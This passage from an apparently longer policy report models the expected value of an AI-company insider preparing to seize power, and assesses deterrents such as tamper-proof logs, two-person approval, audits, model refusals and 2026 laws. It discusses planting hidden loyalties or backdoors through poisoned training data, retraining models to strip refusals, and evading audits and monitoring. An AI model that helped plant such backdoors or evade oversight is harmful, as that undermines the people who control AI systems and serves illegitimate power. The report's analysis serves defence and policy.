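Armies and governments may take years to become dependent on AI, so an insider who prepares to seize power may have to wait a long time. The worked example assumed only one period of waiting, with a 5% chance of capture. Over a longer wait, the insider runs that risk repeatedly, and other events may end the option before it becomes useful.

### The price of a long wait

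Suppose the insider faces a 5% chance of capture every quarter and finds out only at the end whether conditions are good. Nothing else in the example changes. Preparing takes an effort of 0.5, capture costs 10, and reaching the end uncaught is worth 0.10 × 68 = 6.8. The chance of getting through n quarters uncaught is 0.95ⁿ, so the plan is worth

0.95ⁿ × 6.8 − (1 − 0.95ⁿ) × 10 − 0.5.

For a wait of one quarter, this gives the original value of +5.5. The value falls to +3.2 for four quarters and +0.6 for eight. It is still just above zero at nine quarters, but by twelve quarters (three years) it is −1.4, because the chance of capture during the wait has reached 46%.

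The table below gives the longest wait, in quarters, for which preparing still has a positive value.

| Chance of capture each quarter | If capture costs 10 | If it costs 30 | If it costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 | 18 | 9 |
| 2% | 23 | 9 | 4 |
| 5% | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 0 |

If exposure would ruin the insider as completely as a failed attempt, a 5% quarterly risk of exposure makes the option worth holding for only three months. An insider who has to spend 0.5 in effort every quarter, instead of once at the start, can hold the option for five quarters rather than nine.

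The formula understates the plan's value to the insider because it assumes that news arrives only at the end. If each quarter instead brings a one-in-twelve chance that the conditions become clear, the average wait is still twelve quarters, but the plan is worth −0.2 instead of −1.4. The value is higher because the insider gains more from early news than they lose from late news.

It also assumes that every insider runs the same risk. Half of them might instead have left a trace that gives them a 10% chance of capture each quarter, while the other half have left none, and no insider knows which group they are in. The average risk in the first quarter is still 5%. But those who left a trace tend to be caught early, so 64% of the whole group avoid capture for twelve quarters instead of 54%, and the plan is worth +0.3. However, detection tools may improve during the wait, which would make old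 evidence more dangerous.

An insider who can choose when to prepare would avoid most of this loss by starting late. Doing nothing for eleven quarters and preparing only in the twelfth is worth the full +5.5. The option argument therefore gives insiders a reason to prepare early only when a step will be harder or impossible later, for example because the company is about to tighten its controls. Other insiders do better to carry on as normal until late in the period, which makes them hard to spot.

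### What cuts the wait short

A share option has a stated expiry date, but Trigeorgis and Reuer point out that a real option often has no clear one, because an unexpected rival can end it.

An insider could lose the option in several ways. A board can dismiss a chief executive, who then immediately loses access to the models. A rival company can catch up, so that the insider's best model no longer gives much advantage. The company or the government can start to log and review what senior staff do. A new model can replace the one that carries a hidden loyalty.

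Suppose there is a 10% chance each quarter that something of this kind ends the option without otherwise harming the insider. The longest worthwhile wait then falls from nine quarters to six, and the value of waiting one year falls from +3.2 to +1.5. Assuming no other harm is optimistic for the insider, because the event that ends the option could also expose the preparation. A new chief executive may read the old one's logs, and an auditor who arrives to prevent future misuse may find past misuse.

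### Rivals and the pressure to act early

Trigeorgis and Reuer explain that when competing firms hold the same option, one firm's move can reduce what the others gain by waiting, and fear of this can lead firms to commit early or on a larger scale. Insiders at different AI companies might be in this position, because only one of them could rule a given country.

The threat from a rival must be strong to make waiting the worse choice. For an insider who has seen favourable signs of the kind described earlier, which are right 10 times in 19, an attempt now has a 43% chance of success and is worth +8.9. Waiting another quarter to find out for certain is worth 0.95 × (10/19) × 68 − 0.5 = +33.5. The insider therefore waits, unless a rival is more than about 72% likely to close off the opportunity first.

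That figure assumes that losing the opportunity leaves the insider no worse off than before. If the rival would seize power and ruin the insider, a loss of 60, acting becomes the insider's better choice once the rival's chance of doing so first exceeds about 27%. The insider then makes the attempt with a 43% chance of success, when waiting a little might have shown that it was hopeless or raised the chance to 80%.

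The threat of a ruinous takeover by someone else can also drive an insider who has seen no signs at all to act. An immediate attempt is worth −44.3 in the original example, but it beats waiting if that takeover is more than about 79% likely. The sceptic compared an attempt with a comfortable life, which this insider no longer expects to have.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies an extreme case of this pressure, in which two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of intellectual work that people can. The first state to deploy wins a prize if the AI is safe, but if it isn't, the catastrophe hits both states equally. The paper doesn't address insiders or coups.

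Some new letters will avoid a clash with those used above. Let W be the prize, a the chance that the AI is safe, R the cost of catastrophe to each state, and C the cost of deploying. If the loser of the race gets no share of the prize, the two payoffs are

- for the state that deploys first: aW − (1 − a)R − C
- for the other state: −(1 − a)R

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever aW is greater than C, however large R is.

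In an invented example, the prize is 100, the chance of safety is 50%, the loss from a catastrophe is 200 and the cost of deploying is 10. The first state to deploy expects 50 − 100 − 10 = −60 and the second expects −100, so each would rather go first, even though it expects a loss by doing so. With these figures, a state races for any prize above 20, but it expects a net gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds 220. Tan calls the range between those two values the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the lower limit would stay at 20 and the upper one would rise to 420, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which both states race despite expecting a loss.

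The result is even worse when each side thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose a state believes its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 40% chance. Going first then seems to reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 20, which is more than the cost of deploying, so the state would race even if there were no prize for winning. Tan calls this a "saviour premium". It could apply to an insider who does not want power but is sure that the person most likely to seize it would be a disaster.

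In other respects the model fits insiders poorly. An insider who stayed out would keep most of what a failed attempt would take from them, such as their fortune or freedom, so those losses don't cancel out. Tan shows that a penalty that falls only on the side that deploys does restrain it. If unsafe deployment carried a private penalty of 60 in the example, states would race only for a prize above 80, rather than above 20. The threat of prison should likewise restrain an insider, except one who expects to end up in prison anyway if a rival wins.

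Tan's model also assumes that a race is under way. A state compares deploying first with its rival deploying first, but not with neither deploying. Tan contrasts this with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who looked at the decision before a race begins and found that restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan uses the language of real options, but he compares payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting to future research. The older option models he builds on include that value. In one by Weeds, enough uncertainty leads both competitors to delay. So competition makes early action more likely, but it doesn't always remove the reason to wait.

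Tan expects reliable monitoring of rivals to calm a race while both sides are far from the finish, since neither needs to fear a surprise. But near the end, a side that learns it is about to lose may rush to deploy whatever it has.

### Plans that are hard to drop

The calculations so far assume that an insider who gets bad news stops. In *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), Adner and Levinthal argue that businesses often wrongly make the same assumption. An option limits losses only because its holder can walk away. If nobody can bring themselves to abandon a plan, they will keep spending on it even after bad news.

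The holder of a share option can wait and see, because the holder cannot affect what the share is worth and everyone can see its market price. A firm developing a new product has to "act and see", because it learns about the product's prospects by working on it, and that work changes the prospects.

An insider would often be in the second position. Someone who ignores the board once, to see how much it will tolerate, may learn that it tolerates a good deal, but the board may be more watchful next time. The test changes both the chance of capture and the chance of success, so the insider can't treat either as fixed.

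Failure is also hard to recognise. A company can prove that a product works by selling it, but a bad result never proves that the product couldn't succeed with more time, more money or different customers. Adner and Levinthal think this makes it hard to say when a firm should stop, especially when the option has no expiry date. Managers at one technology company told them about a "death row" of projects that the company had agreed to close but kept running. An insider could similarly keep finding that conditions aren't quite bad enough to give up. If the chance of being caught is 5% a quarter, holding on for nine quarters in the hope of better news brings the total chance to 37%.

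Their remedy is to fix the goals and deadlines in advance and have someone who isn't attached to the project apply them. Senior executives can do this because they oversee many projects, whereas a manager whose career depends on one project will always see promise in it. A person with a secret plan has no such overseer. They set the deadline and judge whether it has passed, and they have more invested in the plan than anyone else.

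A sufficiently cold-blooded insider might avoid these failures of discipline, but strict discipline has its own drawbacks. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), a response to their critics, Adner and Levinthal argue that treating the problem in firms as one of implementation ignores what a firm loses by abandoning projects efficiently. A rigid deadline also makes the firm drop ideas that it discovered along the way. Similarly, an insider who swore to give up after a year would sometimes do so just before the opportunity came.

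Discipline wouldn't always lead an insider to stop. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) describes "rational escalation", in which costs already sunk give a firm a sound reason to carry on. In the example, the long wait of twelve quarters was a losing plan from the start. But an insider who began it anyway and got through the first year uncaught has already made the effort and has only eight quarters of risk ahead. Carrying on is then worth +1.1, and after two years it is worth +3.7, so the insider has less and less reason to stop.

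#### Evidence and accomplices

That calculation assumes that the danger ends when the insider stops, which is untrue if the insider has planted a loyalty that someone could still find. Suppose an abandoned plan has a 1% chance of being discovered each quarter for ten years, or 33% overall. If discovery means a loss of 10, this remaining risk lowers the value of preparing for a single quarter from +5.5 to +2.6. If it means a loss of 60, the value falls from +3.0 to −14.0.

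A careful insider would therefore avoid leaving such evidence. But an insider who has already left it can no longer become safe by giving up the plan. If the old evidence is just as likely to come to light whether or not the plan continues, keeping the option adds no risk, so the insider might as well keep it.

An accomplice who knows about an abandoned plan can also demand money or promotion to keep quiet. The threat is somewhat credible in places where conspirators can clear themselves only by thwarting the conspiracy, because informing might clear the accomplice. If the insider settles by giving up 5, half of what the insider would lose if exposed, preparing is worth +1.2. With two accomplices who each get 5, it is worth −3.1.

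If an insider cannot abandon the plan, or their accomplices will not, the attempt can go ahead when it should not, just as it can if the insider misreads the conditions. Most people would struggle to know in advance whether they could stop.

### Keeping the option "just in case"

An insider might say they have no plan to seize power and only want to keep the possibility open. Whether that counts as intending a seizure depends on what they have decided.

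The leader in the worked example has decided to attempt a seizure if conditions are good and do nothing otherwise, which is a conditional intention. The philosopher Gregory Kavka examined intentions of this kind in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He imagined someone who can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation would kill innocent people and do no good. Kavka concluded that forming this intention could be right even though acting on it would be wrong.

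An insider can't use that defence. Kavka's retaliator forms the intention to prevent the occasion for acting on it, whereas the insider is waiting for a chance to act. If a seizure would be wrong in good conditions, nothing justifies planning to carry one out then.

Other insiders may really be undecided, wanting the choice later without knowing what they would choose. This is different from intending to make an attempt, but they still can't consistently prepare while believing they would almost certainly never make one. In the example, preparation benefits them only if they make an attempt, so it is worthwhile only if they think the probability that they would do so in good conditions is above about 15%.

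Kavka's later article *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) helps to show why calling the option a mere precaution doesn't change this. In the puzzle, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon that would make them ill for a day. The money depends only on the intention, so they could collect it and then not drink. Kavka argued that people would find it very hard to win the money. They know they will have no reason to drink when the time comes, and nobody can intend to do something merely because the intention would be useful; they need a reason to do the thing itself. An insider who has a strong reason to act when conditions are good, and who takes risks now to be able to, is close to intending to act, even if they call the plan a precaution.

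Another motive for holding an option without using it is that other people may treat its holder with more respect. A chief executive whom the government suspects of being able to seize power might get better terms from it. But this works only if the government has that suspicion, so the insider would have to give up some deniability. States that could build nuclear weapons have dealt with this problem for decades.

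### States that could build a bomb

Nuclear hedging is the best-documented case of holding a dangerous option for a long time. Many people in the 1960s feared that dozens of states would acquire nuclear weapons. In *Never Say Never Again*, Ariel Levite set out to explain why this had not happened, and identified hedging as a national strategy between pursuing nuclear weapons and giving them up.

*Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) defines a hedging state as one that develops the capabilities it would need to build nuclear weapons but chooses, for the time being, to go no further. At the most advanced stage, called the threshold, the state could produce at least one device within about three to six months of deciding to. The paper distinguishes hedging from latency, in which a state acquires similar capabilities through a civil programme without intending to create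 an option. Intent also distinguishes an insider who prepares from an executive whose job happens to provide powerful models. The political scientist Vipin Narang, in Michael Shellenberger's interview *How Nations Go Nuclear*, also contrasts hedging with "sprinting", in which a state builds the weapon as fast as it can.

Such options have ended in very different ways. India had reached the nuclear threshold before 1974, when it tested a device that it described as peaceful. According to Levite and Dalton, it probably stayed at the threshold until the late 1980s or early 1990s, when it decided to manufacture weapons. It tested them openly in 1998. India therefore held the option for about fifteen years before exercising it.

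Japan has had much of the technology needed for a nuclear weapon since the 1970s and could probably build one within months. Levite and Dalton find little public evidence that it is actively planning to, which makes its position look more like latency than hedging. For an insider to hold the option in the worked example for fifty years, the chance of capture would have to stay below about 0.23% a quarter. Japan's case shows that it is possible to hold such a capability for that long when it has a convincing civilian use.

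Iran was less successful at holding its nuclear option. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of its atomic energy organisation, compared its programme to a car for which it had made the engine and the gearbox. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, and *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, says the country suffered "substantial setbacks". Levite and Dalton count Iran, like Iraq, among the states that others have stopped, but add "to date" for Iran.

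Most states that came close to building nuclear weapons voluntarily stopped or reversed course. Levite attributes much of this restraint to the United States, because it created a political climate that gave states reason to forgo the weapons. In this report's terms, the United States raised B, the value of carrying on as before. That effect can be reversed. Levite and Dalton report that some American allies, fearing that Washington will abandon them, are again considering their nuclear options. In June 2026 Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from the country's energy law.

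Inspections hinder some kinds of nuclear hedging more than others. A threshold strategy depends on getting close to a weapon without clearly breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a state might even welcome inspectors to make its programme look legitimate. It can therefore easily continue activities that a civil programme needs, but inspections make other activities harder to explain. Levite and Dalton note that uranium enriched above 20% has few legitimate peaceful uses, and Iran had reached 60%, which the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said no other country without nuclear weapons was doing. A Washington Institute monograph describes the overt route to a bomb as highly risky and names North Korea as the only treaty member to have taken it.

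Preventive attacks make hedging riskier more directly, because a state can now lose its facilities, and suffer a war, before it has built a weapon. It is uncertain whether this discourages hedging. Levite and Dalton suggest that some governments may look at Iran and reconsider whether staying at the nuclear threshold is worth the risk, while others, perhaps including Iran itself, may conclude that only nuclear weapons would have protected them. States that draw the second conclusion have a reason to build weapons quickly rather than stay at the threshold.

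These cases apply only partly to an executive, because a state can survive exposure and negotiate afterwards, and no board can dismiss it. But anyone who tries to shut down an insider's option may face the same split response. In the worked example, an insider who has seen no favourable signs would give up when faced with an imminent audit, since an immediate attempt is worth −44.3. For an insider who has already seen favourable signs, an attempt is worth +8.9, so they would have a reason to act before the auditors arrive.

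## What would make the option worthless

A surprise audit may hasten an insider's attempt. But if insiders had expected audits all along, fewer would have prepared. The table below shows how changes of this kind affect the worked example. Its last column gives the chance of ending up in power for a leader who prepares only if doing so has a positive value. That chance is zero when the value is negative, because the leader never starts.

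| Change to the example | Value of an attempt now | Value of preparing and waiting | Chance of a successful seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −44.3 | +5.5 | 7.6% |
| A failed attempt costs 120, not 60 | −98.4 | +4.3 | 7.6% |
| The chance of capture while preparing is 20%, not 5% | −44.3 | +2.9 | 6.4% |
| Capture while preparing costs 60, not 10 | −44.3 | +3.0 | 7.6% |
| Both changes to capture | −44.3 | −7.1 | 0% |
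| Good conditions are half as likely | −50.6 | +2.2 | 3.8% |
| The chance of success in good conditions is 40%, not 80% | −50.7 | −0.6 | 0% |

Doubling the penalty for a failed attempt, L, from 60 to 120 makes an immediate attempt look far worse but hardly affects a leader who waits. That leader fails openly only 1.9% of the time, so the increase raises the expected loss by only about 1.1. If nothing else changed, L would have to rise to about 347, almost six times its original value, to make the option worthless.

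Raising the chance of catching preparation and raising the penalty for it work much better together than separately, because the insider's expected loss from being caught is the probability of capture (q) multiplied by the loss if caught (D). Either change alone leaves preparing worth about +3 to the insider.

Penalties don't change what the leader does until they make preparing a losing plan. Better detection and fewer opportunities reduce the danger even if the leader prepares anyway, which matters most with a fanatic. If V is 1,000, both changes to capture still leave preparing worth +50.5, and the leader seizes power 6.4% of the time. Cutting the best chance of success to 40% doesn't deter this leader either, but it halves the chance of a seizure to 3.8%.

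Still, penalties for failed attempts have two uses. The first is against an option that a leader has by default. If a leader's ordinary access already gives a 50% chance of success under good conditions, the leader doesn't need to prepare, so q and D don't matter. Doubling L, the loss from a failed attempt, raises the break-even chance from 37.5% to 54.5%. That is above the leader's 50%, so the option becomes worthless.

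A higher L also makes it safer to punish preparation severely. Suppose an insider has left evidence and learns that someone is certain to find it. If capture means a loss of 60 and an immediate attempt means an average loss of 44.3, the insider does better to attempt a seizure, even without any sign that it will succeed. With L at 120, the average loss from an attempt is 98.4, so the insider does better to accept capture. Leniency for people who confess would help too.

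### Making preparation easier to catch

An access log records who used a model, when and for what. For models without safeguards, Davidson and colleagues recommend allowing access only through an interface that logs and monitors every use, or only with permission from several people. They see senior executives as the greatest threat, so these controls have to work against them too.

Banerjee and Aarne include tamper-proof logging among their basic protections. In one common design, each entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry, so editing or deleting an entry creates a mismatch. If the company also sends copies to an outside body, an executive can't hide the mismatch without that body's help.

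Reviewers can catch someone from a log only if they read it with enough context. Davidson and colleagues note that some steps towards a coup look like lawful lobbying, and that searching for security flaws is also the first step in fixing them. A pattern may appear only over many sessions. They therefore suggest that reviewers also look at the user's role, since a request that is normal for a security engineer could be odd for a chief executive.

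Requiring approval from two people forces the insider to find a collaborator or deceive an approver. If a second approver would recognise and report a suspicious request 30% of the time, the total chance of capture rises from 5% to 33.5%. The value of preparing then falls to +0.7 if the loss from capture is 10, or to −16.1 if it is 60. A second approver adds almost no protection if the executive can dismiss them and they sign whatever arrives. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose dividing development between teams, and keeping different human teams in control of different stages even after AI can do all the work.

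Auditors need more than the finished model. Davidson and colleagues would also give them its internals, the training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. Random checks of the data can easily miss a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models of various sizes. If those 250 were hidden among a billion documents, an auditor who read a random million would have a 22% chance of seeing any of them. A record of where each batch of data came from and who added it would narrow the search.

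The company can also compute a digital fingerprint of a model as soon as training ends and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. If the model later doesn't match it, the company knows that somebody has altered the model. This doesn't help if the insider planted the loyalty during training, before the fingerprint was computed.

Colleagues may notice what auditors miss, but they have to be willing to report it. Suppose five people each see something odd. If each has a 4% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. If legal protection and a safe channel raise each person's chance to 15%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 56%. This safeguard weakens as AI replaces staff. With one human witness left, the chance is 15% even with those protections. Davidson and colleagues therefore also propose configuring AI systems to alert independent parties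 when someone asks for help with a coup.

Employees who can't tell why colleagues lost their jobs may be slower to raise concerns of any kind. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thought the reasons it gave them were weak and probably a pretext. OpenAI later referred to a bigger breach of trust without explaining exactly what it was, and the *Wall Street Journal* traced the dismissals to a leak investigation. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argued that the firings exposed the risks of self-policing. The dispute had nothing to do with a coup, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals.

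### Closing off the best opportunities

Other safeguards reduce p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Halving p from 80% to 40% is harder than it sounds, because the odds of success have to fall sixfold, from 4 to 1 in favour to 3 to 2 against.

Developers can train models to refuse to help anyone seize power. Davidson and colleagues propose, among other rules, that AI systems should follow the law, and that systems used for AI research should refuse to help plant secret loyalties or bypass security. How well such refusals deter an insider depends on when the insider discovers them. If the model refuses only at the decisive moment, and the attempt then fails, a refusal rate above about 45% makes preparing not worthwhile. If the insider can test the model beforehand and give up without further loss, the rate has to exceed about 84%. Logging helps because it makes such tests risky.

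A leader could get around a model's refusals by using a version without safeguards. Davidson and colleagues raise the possibility of companies not training such versions at all, but researchers routinely retrain models, and any retraining can remove a refusal. Davidson and colleagues consider this problem unsolved.

Sharing AI capabilities reduces an insider's advantage, but how widely a company should share a capability depends on what it is. Davidson and colleagues would share skill at political strategy broadly, and give AI research capabilities to employees and auditors so that they could detect sophisticated hidden loyalties in AI systems. They would give hacking capabilities first to people who defend important systems. They would keep weapons design capabilities from the public but have several government bodies oversee them. Armies should also buy from several independent AI developers,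 so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI could not give anyone control of all their weapons.

These measures may work better than the arithmetic implies. Davidson and colleagues suggest that opportunists might contemplate seizing power only if a clear opportunity appears, so a person who never sees an 80% chance may never do the calculation. Companies therefore have a reason to adopt even safeguards that a determined leader could later remove, because an opportunist would have to act conspicuously before the opportunity existed.

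### Rules in force by December 2026

The rules for AI companies mostly concern accidents, terrorists and models that escape control. They only partly cover threats from a company's own leaders.

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude must never help any person or group attempt to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic itself asks. As written, this covers requests from the chief executive, but the constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models and exempts some specialised ones, and the company can rewrite it. The rule is a strong safeguard only if leaders cannot obtain a different model or change the rule without others noticing.

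California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased models from unauthorised modification by "internal or external parties". Those parties could include an executive who tampers with a model, unless the executive can authorise the change. SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report certain dangers or violations. But it defines catastrophic risk in terms of events such as mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage, caused in specified ways, so a quiet plan to seize power may not qualify.

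New York's RAISE Act also requires safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the legal news service Mondaq. Illinois has passed its own frontier law, SB 315. As Wiblin describes them, the main laws in these three states cover published safety plans and tests, independent evaluations and incident reports. These duties fall on companies, but they may expose an insider indirectly if an evaluator asks who has access to what.

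Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes security against insiders. Fines for breaking these duties fall on the company. The duties apply to models on the EU market, so it is less clear how far they cover a model that a developer keeps for itself.

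Lina Khan notes in *Slippery slop* that executives can already be personally liable for unlawful activity and that criminal law covers the worst corporate conduct. That liability matters to an insider who has broken a law, but many deniable steps are legal.

#### The White House accord and outside evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026) described it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* commits each company to four layers of control: technical monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all three.

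An independent board committee could check a chief executive's power. But the accord's technical monitoring focuses on what models do, in areas such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the text does not explicitly require logs of how executives use the models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. A leader who chooses the auditor and dominates the board would have little to fear from the accord.

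Boards also respond to outside pressure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. The board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump had lobbied it directly. The affair concerned his private life and suspected foreign intelligence, not a plan to seize power. But it shows a chief executive with a powerful ally losing his post only briefly, and an insider who expected the same would give D a low value.

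Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company and observe its development work day to day. The news agency ANI reported in September that Anthropic had committed to having them and that OpenAI had pledged to do the same. Continuous observation is harder for an insider to plan around than an annual audit. But it covers the company's leaders only if the evaluators can see how those leaders use the models and can report to someone the leaders do not control. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argued that outside auditors might have financial or personal ties to Anthropic. That accusation is partisan, but the same concern applies to any company that pays or selects its evaluators.

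Hot Air also set out the legislative principles that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 30 November. They include embedded evaluators and a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or deploys it internally, and would let the government block internal use as well as release. A law like this would cover the period when privileged access is most valuable.

#### The federal bills

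Anthropic had earlier circulated a much weaker draft to lawmakers, which *Politico* published in October. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the draft's main test would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. That test would not cover a person who used an obedient model to gain power by persuasion.

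Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises the draft bill for letting evaluators certify themselves, which would encourage them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the results. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington before it could stop a model, and each week this took would help an insider who is already acting. Wiblin adds that each order would expire after 45 days.

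The draft would also override many state laws. Hashim and Wiblin both read this as an attempt to stop states from halting a dangerous model themselves, though Wiblin noticed that the leaked text doesn't connect the relevant clause to the part that limits state powers. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the wording on state laws. The draft would also protect whistleblowers, and Hashim praised its provisions on company security.

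Congress was considering several rival proposals. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would originally have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, a process that might pass a hidden loyalty from one model to the next.

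Three other representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would include outside checks, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains, it covers only systems that a company offers to others. It would therefore not apply to an insider's unreleased model. None of these proposals had become law by the start of December.

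### What the safeguards cost

Many security measures slow people down. Researchers who need a second signature for every experiment will run fewer experiments, which matters to a company worried about its competitors. Davidson and colleagues add that some measures create legal risk.

A slow safeguard also gives a plotter an innocent excuse for removing it. Suppose 80% of plotters would scrap a certain control. If it is so cumbersome that 40% of innocent executives would scrap it too, its removal is as weak a signal as the common step in the earlier example, and suspicion should rise from 1% to only about 2%. If the control is convenient and only 2% of innocent executives would scrap it, suspicion should rise to 29%. Spending money to make a safeguard more convenient therefore also makes its removal stronger evidence of a plot.

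False accusations are a larger problem when plotters are rare. In the earlier group of 100,000 executives, 1,000 of whom are plotters, an audit that flags 80% of the plotters and 2% of the innocents would flag 800 plotters and 1,980 innocents. Dismissing everyone flagged would punish more than two innocent people for each plotter. If a closer investigation then confirmed 80% of the flagged plotters but only 5% of the flagged innocents, 640 plotters and 99 innocents would remain. The severe penalty that makes D large should be imposed only after the closer investigation, while the first flag might justify no more than a temporary limit on access.

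Restrictions meant to keep dangerous models from terrorists can help an insider who is exempt from them, so Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing dangerous capabilities with a few trusted bodies that monitor one another. Withholding a capability from everyone is safe only if nobody can bypass the restriction, since the first person to do so would be the only one with access. Sharing also carries risk, because each additional holder might leak or misuse the model.

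Government control can also concentrate power. Wiblin argues that the most dangerous arrangement puts AI companies under the people who already command the army and the intelligence services. A power that lets a president stop a reckless chief executive could also let a president bully companies or take over their models. He suggests letting California and other states keep their own authority, or at least allowing state attorneys general to ask the court for a stop order. This would lower the insider's p without raising the president's as much, although companies would face more regulators and perhaps contradictory orders.

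### Giving the option up

A leader could also give up the option voluntarily, by accepting logs that others control, surrendering personal permission to alter models, or handing some decisions to an independent board. A leader who would never use the option would lose only some convenience.

Whether an executive accepts such limits would also be evidence about whether they are plotting. Suppose observers initially see a 1% chance that an executive is a plotter, and that 90% of innocent executives would accept the limits but only 30% of plotters would. Their estimate should fall to about 0.3% if the executive accepts and rise to about 7% if the executive refuses. Refusal would therefore be weak evidence of a plot, but a board could reasonably ask for an explanation.

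Even a tempted leader has a reason to give up the option if rivals give up theirs. Suppose three companies have leaders like the one in the worked example, and each would lose 60 if another seized power. Each leader's own option is worth 5.5. If the rivals' attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the two succeeds is about 15%, an expected loss of 8.8. Because this loss exceeds the option's value, all three would be better off if none had the option. But each would do better still by keeping it while the others gave theirs up, so none can rely on promises alone. Davidson and colleagues make the related point that leaders who don't yet know which of them will have the chance to seize power all have an interest in preventing a seizure.

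OpenAI's founders argued about this in 2017, when they were discussing a for-profit company that Elon Musk, at least at first, wanted to control. In September, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to absolute control over artificial general intelligence. Musk had told them he did not want such control, and he worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of rival DeepMind, might create an AI dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman shared that worry, but thought it a bad idea to respond with a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to, when other structures would avoid that possibility.

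The email became public in 2024 during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI reproduced it that December in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. OpenAI had an interest in making Musk look bad, but the email's argument does not depend on his character. Sutskever and Brockman objected to what the structure would allow, whatever Musk intended. They also asked Sam Altman, who later became chief executive, why that title mattered so much to him. Musk rejected their message, the negotiations failed, and he left OpenAI's board the following year.

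It is easier to prevent anyone from getting such an option than to take it away later. A chief executive who gives up special access but can restore it with one instruction still has the option, with a short delay. Davidson and colleagues think safeguards last longer when removing them needs someone else's consent, as with terms in a government contract, or takes something away from other powerful people who would resist.
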